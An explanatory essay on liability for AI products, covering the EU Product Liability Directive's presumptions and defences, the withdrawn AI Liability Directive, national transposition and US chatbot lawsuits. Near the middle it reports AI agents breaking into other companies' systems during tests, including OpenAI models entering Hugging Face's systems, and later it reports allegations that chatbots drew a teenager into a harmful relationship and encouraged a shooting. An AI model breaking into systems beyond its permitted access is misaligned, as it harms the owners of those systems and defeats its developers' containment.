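The presumption based on a broken safety rule is weaker in the first years, because a maker cannot break a duty on training data before it applies in August 2028. Until then, a worker has to rely on older machinery rules or on one of the other presumptions. Delaying the safety rules has therefore made some lawsuits harder.

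Earlier judgments on medical products, like the presumptions, ease the victim's burden of proof. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that courts could treat a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator as defective if it belonged to a group that failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. This reasoning suits software well because every robot with the same version of the detector runs an exact copy, whereas two pacemakers from the same factory may differ slightly. Proof of a defect in one warehouse should therefore help a victim in another.

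Businesses worry that the presumptions go too far. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission to explain how courts should apply them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. The worry has an economic basis. Suppose each robot also had a 0.5% chance of being present at a €1 million accident that its detector did not cause. If courts wrongly held the maker liable for all these accidents, each robot would cost it another €5,000 on average, with or without the heat sensor. The maker would have to raise its prices but would have no more reason to be careful, and a warehouse might keep its forklifts even if the robot was safer.

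### How the maker can reply

The maker may disprove anything the court has presumed, and its best defence is a detailed log. The log might show, for example, that the robot braked at once but the worker had stepped out half a metre in front of it. A maker that records little saves some storage but loses this evidence.

It can also rely on one of several defences, though opacity weakens them more than a maker might hope.

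- *The defect arose after the sale.* This defence fails if the defect comes from software that the maker still controls, including a bad update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Under the 1985 directive, the maker could have argued that last month's retraining came too late to count.
- *The law required the feature that caused the harm.* Following the AI Act's general wording would hardly qualify, because it leaves the design to the maker. Nor should following a harmonised standard, since standards are voluntary.
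- *Nobody could have discovered the defect.* The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what this company knew, and it covers the whole period in which the maker controls the product.

A defect can be discoverable even if nobody can explain it, so a system's opacity alone does not establish the defence of undiscoverable defects. Three hundred test runs with kneeling people would have revealed the detector's weakness. The maker has a better argument if the failure occurred only under a rare combination of conditions, such as a wet floor, a yellow jacket and one particular lamp. Even then, a court could ask whether a search using the detector's weights would have found it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

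The worker's own carelessness can reduce her compensation, or in a bad case eliminate it, but someone else's carelessness cannot. If an operator wrongly approved a restart just before the accident, the maker of the defective robot still owes the worker full compensation. Makers therefore have less reason to sell a weak system and count on a tired operator to take the blame. No contract can limit the maker's liability to her, and national law cannot cap it.

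An injured person has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Losses and products outside the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

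The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used even partly for work. Only individuals can claim, so the warehouse company gets nothing for crushed pallets or a lost day's business. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim. If software rejects a job applicant because of her ethnic origin, she may have a claim under other laws, but the directive gives her none. The AI Act regulates such software strictly, but the directive does not cover most of the harm the software can do.

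The talking doll raises a different difficulty, because the recitals state that information is not a product and that product liability does not apply to the content of digital files. If a child eats a poisonous berry because the doll called it safe, the maker could argue that the advice was information. The parents could reply that they are suing over the software that generated the advice, which is a product. The parents' argument seems stronger, because the maker chose the language model, decided how to test it and sold it to children. But courts will have to decide how to distinguish software from information.

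The new rules apply to products first supplied or put into use in the EU after 8 December 2026, regardless of when the accident happens. EU product law generally applies to each item separately, so a robot sold on 8 December stays under the 1985 rules, while an identical one sold the next day comes under the new rules. However, the recitals treat a product as new once it has been substantially modified, even through software alone. An old robot with a fundamentally new detector could therefore come under the new rules, but one that gets only routine corrections would not.

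### Countries that missed the deadline

National parliaments have to turn the directive into law by 9 December 2026. By about September, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, and the law firm found no progress in five others, including Spain and Greece.

Germany has since joined the three. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and that the law was in the official gazette by the end of the month. Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to adopting their laws in the summer.

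A directive binds states, not companies, so in a country that has not yet passed the new law, the worker cannot rely on the directive directly against the maker. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and she may be able to claim damages from the state for its delay, but neither is a good substitute for a clear right to see the log.

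The national laws will also differ. Finland keeps makers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. As Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) point out, the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive", so a victim might obtain the presumption for hard cases when proof is difficult but not excessively so. The directive expressly permits the first departure but not the second, and the dispute may end up before the Court of Justice. Until it is settled, a maker's chance of having to pay for the same accident may depend on the country where it happens.

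### The directive that the EU dropped

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. The German think tank cep contrasts the directive with product liability, which does not depend on fault. The directive's main tools would have been disclosure and a presumption of causation. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, courts could also have presumed that the breach had caused the AI system's output.

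Suppose a company's software automatically rejects job applicants, and its provider never checked the training data for bias, a check the AI Act would require. Under the proposal, an applicant who proved this omission would not also have had to show how it led the software to reject her. Her burden would still have been heavy, because she had to prove fault as national law defined it, and it was not always clear which duties counted. In 2024, for example, the Council of the EU asked whether a deployer's duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights was meant to protect people against the damage they might claim for.

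The proposal also did not apply if the AI system had only provided information for a human decision. If a recruiter read the software's score and then decided to reject an applicant, the ordinary rules would have applied to the applicant's claim. Companies could have used a nominal human reviewer to avoid the directive, much as they can with data protection law.

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was also part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

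The European Parliament took up the subject again on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted it reversed. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger, saying nobody hesitates to hold the manufacturer liable when one explodes in someone's home. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

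Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) recounts that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said the same about autonomous agents a week earlier. But Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right group, is among those who see gaps in the law, so the division does not exactly follow party lines.

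The AI Act is a poor answer to the complaint about compensation, because the fines authorities can impose under it do not go to the people harmed. The Product Liability Directive is a better answer for most physical injuries, and it already covers Van Sparrentak's charger. There is some case for seeing how courts use the new presumptions before adding another law for companies to study and lawyers to dispute.

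Neither law does much for the victim of a break-in during a test. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models entered, is a company, so it cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. The model may also never have been on the market. Hugging Face would have to prove fault under national law, possibly without access to OpenAI's records. The 2022 proposal might not have helped much either, because Hugging Face would have had to show that OpenAI had broken a duty, and the AI Act exempts research. Members who want to close this gap would need a different law, probably with strict liability for dangerous tests. That would give developers a strong reason to contain their models, but it would also make them pay for some accidents that reasonable care could not have prevented, as aircraft operators often do.

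### Chatbots in American courts

American courts are already facing the question that the talking doll raises. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters, and Garcia alleged that its design had drawn her son into a harmful relationship with a chatbot. She also sued the company's founders and Google.

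On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed most of the case to continue. The judge held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. For example, a complaint that the app presented its characters as real people would concern its design, while a complaint about a particular remark would concern its content. The judge also declined, at least at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to AP's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

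The judge was ruling on whether the lawsuit could proceed, and so had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. No court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The judge later refused to let the defendants appeal early, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Other courts may follow it, but they do not have to.

The distinction between design and expression is easier to apply to a conventional program than to a language model. If a programmer had written the doll's answer about the berry, one could point to the sentence and its author. Nobody writes a language model's answer, which results from the training, the instructions and the child's question together. Parents would do better to identify something the maker could have done differently, such as adding a filter for questions about food. They could then test the doll with and without the filter, and would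 not have to explain the model.

In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms were not public at the time. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

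A settlement can compensate a family years earlier than a trial would, and paying it may well make a company more careful. But it is not a finding that the product was defective, and other makers cannot learn from a secret settlement what they should have done or what an accident costs. Character.AI had already stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while the lawsuits were pending. It was also under pressure from regulators and legislators, so the change cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

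The largest group of cases now concerns OpenAI. In one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family argues that ChatGPT is a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This standard is close to the European test. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a California court brought this case and eleven others together in February 2026. In April 2026, a federal judge let a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI continue alongside a related case in a state court, according to Courthouse News. Both decisions concern how the courts organise the cases and don't settle who is right.

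American plaintiffs have some advantages over European ones. They can usually demand a wide range of a company's internal documents before trial, and a jury may award punitive damages. But they lack the directive's presumption for cases that are too complex to prove, so they may have to use those documents to show exactly what was wrong with the design. Eric Goldman, a law professor, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early successes like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought the lawsuits might overwhelm the AI industry.

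Newer cases raise the question of how far makers are responsible for harm to people who aren't their customers. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which the plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Under the EU directive, a bystander can claim for a defective product, as a customer can, and a third party's crime does not reduce the maker's liability. The Florida plaintiff would still have to prove under those rules that the chatbot was defective and that the defect, as well as the gunman, caused her injury.
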